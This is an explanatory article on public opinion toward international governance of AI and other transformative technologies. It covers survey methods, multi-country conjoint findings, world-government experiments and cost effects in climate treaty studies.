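# Public Opinion and the Global Governance of Transformative Technologies: What Persuades Sceptical Audiences

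## What global governance asks of citizens, and how persuasion is measured

Global governance means the rules, treaties and organizations through which states manage a problem together, from loose coordination to binding authority. Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed some form of it for most transformative technologies, meaning those able to change societies or the balance of power worldwide. The first proposals, after 1945, concerned nuclear weapons, and later ones covered gene editing, climate engineering and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Every such arrangement requires participating countries to give up some national sovereignty, a state's right to make its own rules without outside authority. Researchers on public opinion study how citizens weigh that loss, and whether anything they read or hear changes their minds. Sceptical audiences, who oppose or doubt giving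 authority to international bodies before they encounter any message, are the hardest to persuade.

### From shared reports to binding orders

The least demanding form of global governance requires governments only to share information with one another. In September 2026, 22 political leaders, including the heads of government of Australia, Canada and Germany, called for systems to share reports of serious AI safety incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. A country that joins such a system gives up some secrecy but still makes all its own decisions. The leaders also asked United Nations (UN) members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Their statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Two months later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres,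 urged countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

A country gives up more under a treaty with inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes one for AI, under a coalition that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training any AI system with more than 10^24 computing operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need the coalition's approval. Anyone with more than 16 top-grade AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would cede its technological lead,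 that verification might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs.

The strongest form of global governance is a body that can overrule governments. In 1946 the United States proposed one to the UN in the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have owned or managed all atomic activities that could endanger world security, and no state could have used a veto to escape punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the authority was never created. Recent AI proposals are more cautious. In June 2026 the AI company OpenAI suggested an international organization that would allow the world to act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (quoted in Gizmodo, *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*). Helping governments to slow down together is a much weaker power than ordering an unwilling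 one to stop.

The phrase "international regulation of AI" covers all of these arrangements, so one person who supports it in a poll may be thinking of a shared database and another of a foreign inspector in a data centre.

### Why opinion might matter, and why little of it is firm

Public opinion could affect such arrangements at several points. Parliaments ratify treaties, and some countries put them to a referendum. Voters can remove a government that signed, elect one that promises to leave, or vote to leave directly, as Britain did with the European Union in 2016. Compliance then depends partly on legitimacy, which is citizens' belief that an institution exercises its authority appropriately. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people are more likely to comply with rules that match their preferences. This influence is not certain, and an ordinary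 poll measures only whether people support an arrangement, not whether their support survives opposition or whether governments act on it.

Even that yes is often soft. Most people have heard of the UN but know little about how it decides or what its mandate is, and news media cover international bodies less than domestic ones. AI adds its own uncertainty. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, reviewed surveys from many countries and found that a lot of people hold mixed or even inconsistent views. In Britain in September 2023, for example, 64% of adults thought international governments were doing too little to regulate AI, while in another survey 58% doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety. (Those two opinions are compatible, but it is hard to predict how someone who holds both would vote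 on a treaty.)

People without a settled view rely on whatever information the question or the news gives them. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. In a 2005 example from Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured the same policy when it was described as letting them "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide". A cue is a signal of where a government, party, expert or group stands, which people use as a shortcut to an opinion. A Canadian who has never thought about AI incident reports, but trusts Prime Minister Mark Carney, has a reason to favour sharing them once she learns that he signed the leaders' statement, while a neighbour who dislikes him has a reason to oppose it.

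### Polls and survey experiments

An opinion poll asks a sample of people the same questions and uses their answers to estimate what the whole population thinks. Any sample differs a little from the population by chance, and the margin of error describes how large that difference is likely to be. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that, with a margin of 3 points at the usual 95% confidence level, about 95 out of 100 runs of the same survey would give a result within 3 points of the true figure.

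A single poll cannot show what would change people's minds. If people who have read about AI accidents favour a treaty more than others do, the reading may have persuaded them, or they may have read about accidents because they already worried about AI. A survey experiment resolves this by randomly assigning each respondent to a treated group, which reads a message, or a control group, which does not. Both groups then answer the same question. Because the groups were formed by chance, a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the message.

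Suppose 1,000 people take part, 500 in each group. The treated group reads an argument for an international AI treaty, and 56% then support the treaty, compared with 50% of the control group. The estimated effect of the argument is a six-percentage-point increase in support at the time people were asked.

How sure is that figure? The political scientist Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, gives the formula for two independent samples. For each sample, multiply the share who say yes by the share who do not, and divide by the number of people. Add the two results, take the square root and multiply by 1.96:

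1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / 500 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 500) ≈ 0.062

The margin of error for the difference between the two groups is 6.2 points, wider than the 4.4 points for either group alone, because both groups' results are subject to sampling error. The data are therefore consistent with a true effect anywhere from just below zero to about 12 points, and the six-point result narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance. This does not prove that the argument had no effect. Six points remains the best single estimate. With 1,000 people per group, the margin would shrink to 4.4 points and the same result would be significant.

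In practice the margin is often wider than the formula gives, because pollsters usually weight their data so that hard-to-reach people count for their proper share, and weighting adds uncertainty. Langer Research Associates' *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, accounts for this with a "design effect". With a design effect of 1.5, the 6.2 points in the example become 7.6. Langer also warns against confusing statistical with practical significance. With 50,000 people per group, a one-point effect would pass the test easily but might still be too small for any politician to notice.

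Even if the six points are real, they are a net figure. The argument may have moved sixteen people in every hundred towards the treaty and irritated ten others into moving away. No one can tell which individuals moved, because nobody answered both with and without the message. The yes-or-no count also doesn't measure how far people moved. Someone who went from slightly against to slightly in favour adds as much to the total as a thorough convert, while someone who went from furious to doubtful adds nothing. And because people replied two minutes after reading, their answers don't show what they will think next month.

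The effect looks different when measured only among sceptics. Half of the sample would have supported the treaty anyway. If nobody moved away from it, the six extra supporters in every hundred people came from the fifty who would otherwise have withheld support, so the argument persuaded 12% of them. To check this, researchers have to identify the sceptics before showing them the message. Lundgren and Tallberg did so by asking respondents, before the experiment began, whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces [country]'s national sovereignty". People who say yes hold an attitude researchers call internationalism.

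### Conjoint experiments

A treaty has many parts, and an experiment with one message and one control group says little about which part people like. A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Respondents see two proposals side by side, with features that a computer has drawn at random, and choose between them; then they see another pair. Lundgren and Tallberg, who ran such an experiment in seven countries in December 2025, gave each respondent nine pairs of this kind:

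| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The rules would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Those who develop the rules | government authorities | technology firms |
| The rules would apply at the | national level | international level |

The usual summary is the marginal mean. For the international level, it is the share of international proposals that respondents chose, whatever their other features. Respondents must pick one proposal from every pair, so the average over all proposals is 50%. If the marginal mean were, hypothetically, 54% for international proposals and 46% for national ones, being international would help a proposal win, other things being equal on average.

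A marginal mean of 54% for the international level does not mean that 54% of people want international rules, because some chose an international proposal for its promised safety and would have chosen it at the national level too. The scale is also compressed. In about 43% of Lundgren and Tallberg's pairs, both proposals had the same level, so the level could not decide the choice. If people chose the international option whenever the levels differed, its marginal mean would still be only about 79%. The invented 54% therefore means that the international option was chosen in about 57% of the pairs in which the levels differed.

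A forced choice cannot show outright rejection either, because respondents who oppose both proposals must still pick one. The two researchers therefore also had respondents rate each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, show that many published studies compare a feature's effects in different groups but write as if they had compared the groups' levels of support. Imagine that sceptics approve of 40% of treaties without inspections and 50% of treaties with them, while internationalists approve of 60% and 65%. Sceptics approve of inspected treaties less often than internationalists do, but a careless reader could conclude the opposite because inspections add ten points among sceptics and only five among internationalists. Reporting marginal means helps prevent this mistake because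 they show each group's level of support.

### Repeated surveys

To track opinion over months or years, pollsters repeat the same question, either with a fresh sample or with the same people, known as a panel. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a US research centre, asked 1,330 American adults a core set of AI questions in February and March 2026, and asked 1,320 the same questions in June and July (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). If the samples were independent and unweighted, a share near 50% would have to change by almost four points between the two waves before chance became an unlikely explanation. Pew Research Center advises readers to trust a run of polls that move in the same direction over any single jump.

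Such surveys capture the effect of real events on people in their daily lives, which experiments miss. They are poor at identifying causes, because many things happen between March and June and any of them could explain a rise in support. They also depend on identical wording from one survey to the next, and little such data exists on AI. As of April 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI.

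### Standing threats to the evidence

The margin of error covers only chance in sampling, not faults in the questions or the setting. On a remote subject like international authority, those faults can cause larger errors than sampling does.

Some people agree with whatever statement they read. Pew Research Center notes that this tendency is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and recommends asking people to choose between two opposing statements instead. Many surveys on AI still use the agree-or-disagree form. Lundgren and Tallberg used it when they asked whether "AI requires regulation", so their figures for general support may be somewhat too high. Comparisons between randomly formed groups are less affected, because both groups answer the same flawed question.

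Others make up an opinion on the spot, and a list of answers without an "unsure" option can lead them to do so. American polls from 2025 on whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI differed in whether respondents could say they were unsure. The Institute for Family Studies' *New poll shows Americans overwhelmingly oppose federal preemption of state AI regulations* reports that 32% of Donald Trump's voters were unsure, with 43% against the idea and 25% for it. TechNet (2025), an association of technology companies, had respondents choose between two options "even if neither is exactly right", and the answers add up to 100%, with nobody undecided.

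The same dispute shows how a sponsor's wording can affect poll results. In TechNet's poll, 71% preferred "a single national development policy" on AI to 50 states "mandating their own". *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports that 70% of voters said Congress should not prohibit state rules, in response to a question that mentioned the possible loss of online protections for "kids and teens". The two results do not strictly contradict each other, since a voter can want one national policy and still object to losing state laws before it exists. But anyone who saw only one of them would badly misjudge how ready Americans are to move AI rules to a higher level of government, as a treaty would also require.

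Experiments also have weaknesses. The treated group often reads only one side's case, which rarely happens in a real campaign over a treaty. Pollsters can present both sides. In July 2023, after American voters had seen arguments for each, 41% preferred international regulation of AI and 24% preferred national regulation, according to Dreksler and colleagues. That lead is more robust than one measured after a single favourable text, though the remaining 35% chose neither. Most experimenters also ask their question within minutes of the message. Since effects commonly fade, researchers who want to measure lasting change have to ask the same people again weeks later, without repeating the message.

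## What publics now say about international control of AI

Most people in the countries surveyed want rules for AI. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025 whether "AI requires regulation", the average answer was 5.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The lowest national average was 4.8, in India. People disagree much more about whether those rules should be national or international. Their answers vary by country, by the use of AI, and by how much control their own government would lose.

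### A small preference for international rules

Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of choices, respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of that use of AI. They then chose between proposals that differed in purpose, level of governance and who would write the rules.

A proposal's purpose mattered most, with respondents choosing proposals aimed at safety 12.5 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They chose international proposals only 2.9 points more often than national ones, and the gap between governments and firms was the same size. Because there were so many respondents, the margin of error on the international figure is under one point, so the preference is real but small. International proposals won about 53% of the pairs that set them against national ones, while safety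 proposals won about 61% of the pairs that differed in purpose.

A popular purpose can therefore make up for a proposal being national rather than international. If governments write the rules, Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that respondents would choose a national safety proposal about 56% of the time, an international innovation proposal about 47% of the time, and an international safety proposal 59% of the time. But making a proposal international increased support for safety proposals no more than for innovation proposals. The increase should have been larger for safety proposals if people believed that only international rules could make AI safe.

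The international option was also undemanding. The experiment's introduction described it as "rules agreed internationally by many countries" and did not mention inspectors or a body that could overrule governments. Americans, at least, are less keen on a version with a stated drawback. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 Americans in January and February 2026. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 47% supported international cooperation, but only 34% did if the United States had to cede control. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 83% in the same survey supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) until its risks are better understood. Many Americans evidently want a slowdown but do not want to share the decision about it with other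 countries.

### Five countries for, one against, one undecided

The overall preference of 2.9 points is an average across countries whose publics disagree. The table shows Lundgren and Tallberg's results for each country, in percentage points.

| Country | International over national | Safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +7.0 | +14.2 |
| India | +5.4 | +3.0 (not significant) |
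| Brazil | +4.6 | +9.3 |
| Germany | +4.2 | +21.0 |
| United Kingdom | +3.4 | +22.2 |
| United States | +0.4 (not significant) | +16.8 |
| China | −4.0 | +1.3 (not significant) |

The order of the top five is unreliable, since the margins of error for South Africa, India and the UK are about three points each. The American result is more precise, with a margin of 1.3 points, so the average American preference is close to zero. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and favoured governments over technology firms by 10.5 points, the widest such gap in the seven countries.

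Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that citizens of the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international rules because their countries have a competitive position to protect. That is plausible, but two countries are too few to establish it. Germany, India and the UK also rank among the world's top ten in AI, but their citizens prefer international rules. China is the only closed autocracy in the sample, so some respondents there may hesitate to tell a pollster that anyone but their own government should make the rules.

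Distrust of national governments doesn't explain the pattern well either. In 2025, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, as did about two-thirds or more of Germans and South Africans, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. Yet all three publics preferred international rules in the experiment. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 55% trusted their own country, compared with 37% who trusted the United States and 27% who trusted China, according to *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). The experiment made respondents choose one level of regulation, whereas a real treaty would usually operate through national laws. Respondents who trusted their own government and also wanted other countries to follow the same rules could not express both views.

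Support for international rules was strongest in warfare, where the gap was 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 in the workplace and 1.6 in policing. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to the obvious cross-border effects of military AI. A call centre that replaces its staff with AI mostly affects people in one country, while an attack drone is built for use against another. But Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for military AI, and Americans again showed no clear preference.

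These preferences also seem lightly held. Respondents saw the three uses of AI in random order, and their preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger in the last set of choices than in the first. That shift is about as large as the average preference itself, although respondents had read no arguments about international rules in between. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check. Their careless answers probably obscure some real preferences, because the results were slightly more pronounced among people who passed.

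### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

A survey by the American research organisation RAND seems at first to show more enthusiasm for international bodies. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analyses answers from 2,000 American adults, collected in March and April 2025 through RAND's American Life Panel, a standing group of survey participants. When asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% gave a rating of at least 6 out of 10, and 48% gave a 10.

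The researchers then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents chose one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose another answer, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans are broadly open to arrangements that extend beyond any single actor or nation.

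Adding together support for the two partnerships may make international governance look more popular than it is, because a public-private partnership can be entirely American, such as one between the Pentagon and a few Californian companies. The combined figure shows that many people would rather not leave advanced AI to one institution, but not that they want foreign governments involved.

"Manage and operate" is also an odd way to ask about governance. The researchers chose it because they thought the public would find it easier than a question about institutional design, and because some proposals would let only approved bodies run the most powerful systems. But running a system and supervising whoever runs it are separate jobs. A person might trust engineers at a private firm to operate an AI model and still want a government or international agency to inspect their work. The distinction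 affected answers in an earlier American survey by GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI governance, which asked about building and managing AI separately. Americans most trusted the US military and universities to build AI, but they trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage it.

A large group chose "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat these people as having no opinion, because the list had no "don't know" option. Some of their results fit that reading. People who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to choose any of the other answers, which would make sense if "none of the above" attracted those with little interest in the subject. Respondents from households earning $100,000 or more had more than twice the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rather than "none of the above", compared with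 those from households earning under $25,000, perhaps because they follow the topic more closely.

Read literally, though, "none of the above" means that a person trusts none of the institutions on RAND's list, which left out independent experts. In Fathom's survey, 71% trusted such experts, compared with 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. In a Gallup poll reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do so. Respondents who preferred experts had no obvious way to say so in RAND's question. The "none of the above" group therefore probably includes both undecided and distrustful people. A campaign would need to give the undecided a reason to form a view and offer the distrustful a body they find credible.

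### Wanting to lead and to cooperate

Sargent and colleagues claim that Americans can value national leadership in AI and still favour a multinational body. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents to the same survey rated American leadership at 6 or higher out of 10. In the researchers' statistical model, which held income, age and sex constant, each extra point that a respondent gave to American leadership was associated with about 18% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above".

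That comparison shows that people can hold both views, but not that those who want America to lead prefer a multinational partnership to a national body. For each extra point in how much people valued American leadership, the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" rose by about 26%, more than for the multinational option. People who valued leadership more were therefore slightly less inclined to choose a multinational partnership over the US government, although the difference may be due to chance. Concern about Chinese leadership was more clearly associated with choosing the US government and private firms.

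By contrast, each extra point of importance that people attached to monitoring was associated with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership, but only 12% higher odds of choosing the US government. Americans seem to lean towards an international body if they care most about monitoring and a national one if they care most about winning. Since a majority rated both highly, the same person may lean either way depending on which concern is on their mind.

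### Opposition to military AI is conditional

Respondents in the seven-country experiment most wanted international rules for AI in warfare, but that doesn't mean they object to armies using AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the United States. They asked how appropriate people found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), but did not ask about treaties. Three of the uses, such as analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, involved no lethal force. The other three did, and gave the machine progressively more control: identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and destroying enemy units without human intervention.

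People in every country rated the non-lethal uses as more appropriate, on average, than the lethal ones. The fully autonomous weapon was rated lowest everywhere, but only in the UK did its average, 3.89, fall below the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the middle as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) The question described a defensive system, and people might well have rated an offensive one lower. Questions worded differently can find much stronger opposition. In a University of Maryland survey, 74% of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

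Jungherr and colleagues also measured moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions. People who held it strongly were clearly less favourable to the fully autonomous weapon, but no less favourable to the six uses taken together. A treaty against that weapon alone could therefore draw on an existing moral objection, while one that also covered satellite analysis or evacuation planning would forbid uses that most people accept.

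Two further results contradicted the researchers' expectations. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use, perhaps because they thought a powerful technology too dangerous to leave to an enemy. People with more confidence in international rules and cooperation were also slightly more favourable. Both are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show what caused what. But they suggest that people who worry about AI or believe in international cooperation won't necessarily support limits on military AI. The strongest predictor of support for military use was how much good people expected AI to do for society.

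### Who the sceptics are

Only about 5% of the variation in attitudes to military AI was between countries. The rest was between people in the same country, so a national average is a poor guide to who would resist an international agreement. On AI rules in general, people differ most clearly by internationalism, the willingness to cooperate with other countries even if that means giving up some sovereignty. Lundgren and Tallberg found that internationalists clearly preferred international AI rules, while people who rejected such cooperation showed almost no preference either way.

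The people one would most expect to reject international rules were, on average, indifferent between them and national ones. This may be because the proposals never mentioned a loss of sovereignty, which these respondents had just objected to. The average may also combine firm opponents with people who don't mind international rules on a technical subject.

Sceptics of internationalism were, if anything, a little more worried about AI than other people. The correlation between internationalism and seeing AI as a risk was −0.09, where 0 means that two attitudes are unrelated and 1 or −1 means that they match perfectly or are exact opposites. People who saw AI as risky preferred safety over innovation much more strongly than others did, but their views on national and international rules were not very different.

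Internationalism and trust in government were practically unrelated (0.01), so sceptics do not have unusual faith in their own government. They were somewhat less keen on any regulation of AI (0.23), so part of their resistance may be to rules in general. Trust in the UN made only a modest difference to people's preference for international rules. People with high incomes, university education and professional jobs were about as favourable to such rules as people with none of those advantages, which counts against the common idea that international cooperation appeals mainly to elites.

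Left-right ideology did not predict the preference either, but Lundgren and Tallberg measured it with three economic questions, on income equality, public ownership and state provision. Economic views may not match views on international cooperation, since a voter can want both lower taxes and a world climate treaty. Party loyalty captures more of people's views on cooperation than economic views do, and in the United States opinion does divide by party. Fathom found that Americans overall preferred international coordination on artificial general intelligence to full US control by 49% to 41%, but Republicans preferred US control. Vigers and Lall report that in Gallup's poll, 58% of Democrats but only 30% of Republicans wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies. Even so, just 19% of Republicans wanted it to work alone, and others preferred a smaller group of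 close allies.

The party gap is much narrower on whether to regulate AI at all. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found relatively little partisan polarisation on AI in early 2026, which Matt Levendusky, a political scientist there, called "particularly striking" given how divided Americans are on almost everything else. A Republican who wants strict AI rules may become sceptical only when someone proposes that other countries help write them.

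Internationalist attitudes were relatively common in Brazil and India and more mixed in the United States. When Lundgren and Tallberg pooled all seven countries, some of the difference between internationalists and sceptics may have reflected differences between Brazilians and Americans. Research on one country's sceptics may also not apply to another's. A Chinese respondent who prefers national rules lives under a government that already tightly controls technology companies, while an American with the same preference may want very few rules of any kind.

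It is also unclear how much sceptics care, because a forced choice counts a mild leaning the same as a conviction that would decide someone's vote. The question that identifies sceptics doesn't record their reasons either. They might reject cooperation that reduces national sovereignty because they value self-government, think international bodies achieve little, or expect other countries to cheat. A promise of strict inspections might reassure those who expect cheating but alarm those who value self-government.

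## How the design and wording of a proposal change support

Someone who opposes international authority in general may still accept a particular version of it. For example, a person who fears a distant government that nobody can remove might accept one that had to face elections, and a person who values self-government might tolerate a body that could act on only a few problems. Researchers test this with survey experiments, including conjoint experiments.

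### World government with and without limits

In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) tested how the design of a proposal affects support for a world government. Between 2017 and 2021 they surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries that together hold 54% of the world's population. The control group said how far they supported or opposed "the establishment of a world government". They were given no further details, so they could read their own hopes or fears into the phrase. Everyone answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

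Other groups considered a more specific institution. One version would be democratic, representing people worldwide "through free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". Another would have "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, world poverty and international peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. Another group read both descriptions. In 2021, in ten of the countries, the researchers added versions that named the coronavirus pandemic as the global issue.

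The table shows the share in favour, first with every country counting equally and then with each counting in proportion to its population.

| World government | Countries equal | By population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Limited to issues like the pandemic (ten countries) | 64% | 69% |
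| Democratic and limited to issues like the pandemic (ten countries) | 72% | 74% |

When the idea was presented without details, 52% opposed it with all countries weighted equally, and majorities rejected it in 11 of the 17 countries. It won a majority only when larger countries were given more weight, and China and India have two-thirds of the combined population of the countries surveyed.

Mentioning either elections or a limited remit raised support by 18 or 19 points, but mentioning both raised it by only 21. If the two had won over different people, mentioning both should have raised support much more. Most people who could be persuaded seem to have needed only one of these reassurances, and either worked about equally well.

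The promise to leave other matters to national governments reflects the principle of subsidiarity, that each decision belongs at the lowest level able to handle it. The European Union (EU) partly follows this principle, setting common rules on trade but leaving schools to national governments. The promise addresses the fear of losing sovereignty. But Ghassim and Pauli always presented it alongside the list of global issues, so nobody can tell how much of the 18-point rise came from the promise and how much from the appeal of peace and less poverty. The pandemic version offers a hint, because it kept the promise but changed the issue, and support was about the same. It ran in fewer countries, though, and in 2021 the pandemic was itself a strong reason to want global action. The promise also leaves open who would decide which issues are global, and an opponent in a real campaign would probably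 exploit that gap.

The combined version won majorities in 16 of the 17 countries. Support was highest, at 75% to 82%, in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary, and lowest among the 16 in Russia (56%) and Argentina (58%). In China about 71% were in favour, although Chinese respondents preferred national rules in the seven-country AI experiment. These results are compatible, since a person can approve of a global body when asked about it alone and still pick a national one when forced to choose. Chinese support was also mild, with only 6% strongly in favour, compared with 34% in India.

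### Why the United States stands apart

In the United States, 30% of those who answered supported a world government described without details, and 45% supported the combined version. The fuller description therefore raised American support by about 15 points, not much less than elsewhere, but from a much lower starting point. Americans were also the most intense opponents, with 24% strongly against even the combined version.

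In the American sample, 31% skipped the question. The figure was 22% in the United Kingdom, where the polling company offered a "don't know" option that the other main surveys left out, and 1% or less in every other country. If Americans skipped each version equally often, about 31% of all Americans asked said yes to the combined version and 38% said no.

The many missing answers also make the American result less certain. About 735 Americans answered, divided among four versions, or roughly 180 for each. By the usual formula, the margin of error on the 45% is about seven points, so the true figure could be slightly above half. The 70% rejection of a world government without details is far enough above half that a majority clearly opposed it. Ghassim and Pauli also point to other surveys in which most Americans supported a "supranational organization" with power to make binding decisions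 on global problems. That sounds much like a limited world government, so some of the American resistance may be to the name.

Across all 17 countries, people in poorer, weaker, less free and more populous countries tended to be more supportive. Support for the combined version averaged 72% in poorer countries and 66% in richer ones. Democracy Without Borders' *New research*, the two researchers' summary, puts it at 75% in less free countries and 66% in free ones. The researchers suggest several reasons. Citizens of powerful countries have a privileged position to lose, while those of weak countries might gain a say. Richer people may expect a world government to redistribute their wealth. People without free elections at home might hope to get them from a global body, while those who already have them might fear being outvoted by people with less liberal views. Population could matter too,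 because in a world parliament with seats allocated by population, India would have about 20 times as many as Britain.

None of these explanations is based on respondents' stated motives, because the survey did not ask about them. Rich countries also tend to be free and powerful, and 17 countries are too few to separate the effects of wealth, freedom and power. Britain was also surveyed in 2018, six countries in 2019 and the other ten during the pandemic.

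### Who writes an AI agreement, and who joins

Agreements on AI would be much narrower than a world government. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, examined which features people want in one. Between June and August 2024, they ran a conjoint experiment with 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which together attract more than three-quarters of global investment in AI. Respondents compared pairs of international agreements that differed in four ways:

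- 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries would take part.
- The UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together would lead the drafting.
- Enforcement would be global, multilateral or domestic, or there would be none.
- The agreement would cover user data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risks in general.

People's strongest preference was for agreements that included many countries. They also preferred the UN as the lead author in every country surveyed, and strongly supported some forms of enforcement. The researchers had thought that enforcement might put people off by taking away some sovereignty, but might also make an agreement look more effective. The appeal of effectiveness seems to have outweighed the concern about sovereignty, at least when the survey described enforcement only with a short label.

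The preference for the UN fits with the findings of *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026), a survey in which Americans and Chinese each trusted their own government most on AI and their rival least. A draft from either government would therefore start at a disadvantage in the other country. Gallego and colleagues did not test a joint draft by the two governments, which would be closer to the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose.

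Agreements on user data won the most support of any subject in the experiment, yet when the same respondents ranked their worries about AI, they most often named autonomous weapons and job losses. The researchers are unsure why, but suggest that people may think international rules work better for privacy. Familiarity may also help, since people know of data protection laws but few have seen a treaty that protects jobs from software. A campaign that picked its treaty by asking people what they feared most could therefore choose a less popular one.

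Respondents had to choose between international agreements, so the results do not show how many people would prefer no agreement. The four features also did not include a price, so respondents chose without being told what an agreement would cost.

### What people will pay

In experiments on climate treaties, cost affects support more than any other feature. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, tested support for such treaties in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to their earlier working paper, *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012), 8,500 people each saw four pairs of agreements and chose one from each pair. The monthly cost to an average household had five levels, equivalent to 0.5% to 2.5% of national income. The agreements also varied in how many countries took part,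 how they would share the costs, who would monitor emissions, and what would happen to a country that missed its target.

Raising the cost by 0.5% of national income made a person about 20% less likely to support an agreement. An extra cost of £10 a month lowered support by 6.3 percentage points in Britain. An extra €10 lowered it by 2.7 points in France and 1.9 in Germany, and an extra $10 lowered it by 1.7 in the United States. At the American rate, an extra $100 a month would lower support by 17 points.

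Including more countries could win back some of that loss. An agreement with 80 countries had about 20% more support than one with 20, enough to offset a cost increase of 0.5% of national income, and going up to 160 countries added a further 10%. Bechtel and Scheve argue that people see an agreement with more countries as both more effective and fairer. This fits the idea of conditional cooperation, in which people are willing to accept a cost only if others do too.

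Support also depended on how fairly a proposal divided the costs. People responded well to the principles that polluters should pay and that countries should pay what they can afford, especially if rich countries paid more but poorer ones still contributed. They preferred an independent monitor to governments that check themselves, and a small penalty for missing a target to no penalty. These features impose limits on a country, but they also make other countries more likely to do their part.

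The four publics responded similarly to these features, even though their initial support for climate action differed. In the United States, better design raised support from 29% to 47%. American support for world government also rose considerably with a better description, but remained short of a majority.

Later experiments also found that a proposal's design affects support. *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2019) surveyed about 3,000 people in each of China and the United States and found strong preferences about treaty design in both, so sensitivity to design isn't limited to Western democracies. In April 2021, *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* asked 1,751 Americans to compare agreements to vaccinate the world. Cost again had the largest effect. An agreement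 that cost each household $20 was 18 percentage points less likely to win support than one that cost $1, and even $5 lowered support by seven points. At $20 each, the roughly 120 million American households would raise $2.4 billion, less than a twentieth of the $50 billion needed to vaccinate 70% of the world's people.

An extra $19 thus reduced support for the vaccine agreement by 18 points, while an extra $10 every month reduced support for a climate agreement by fewer than two. This is probably because respondents judged each price against the others they saw, rather than because Americans value the two goals differently. A price of $20 was expensive in an experiment where some agreements cost $1. Conjoint experiments are therefore better at showing that people dislike higher costs than at showing how much they would pay.

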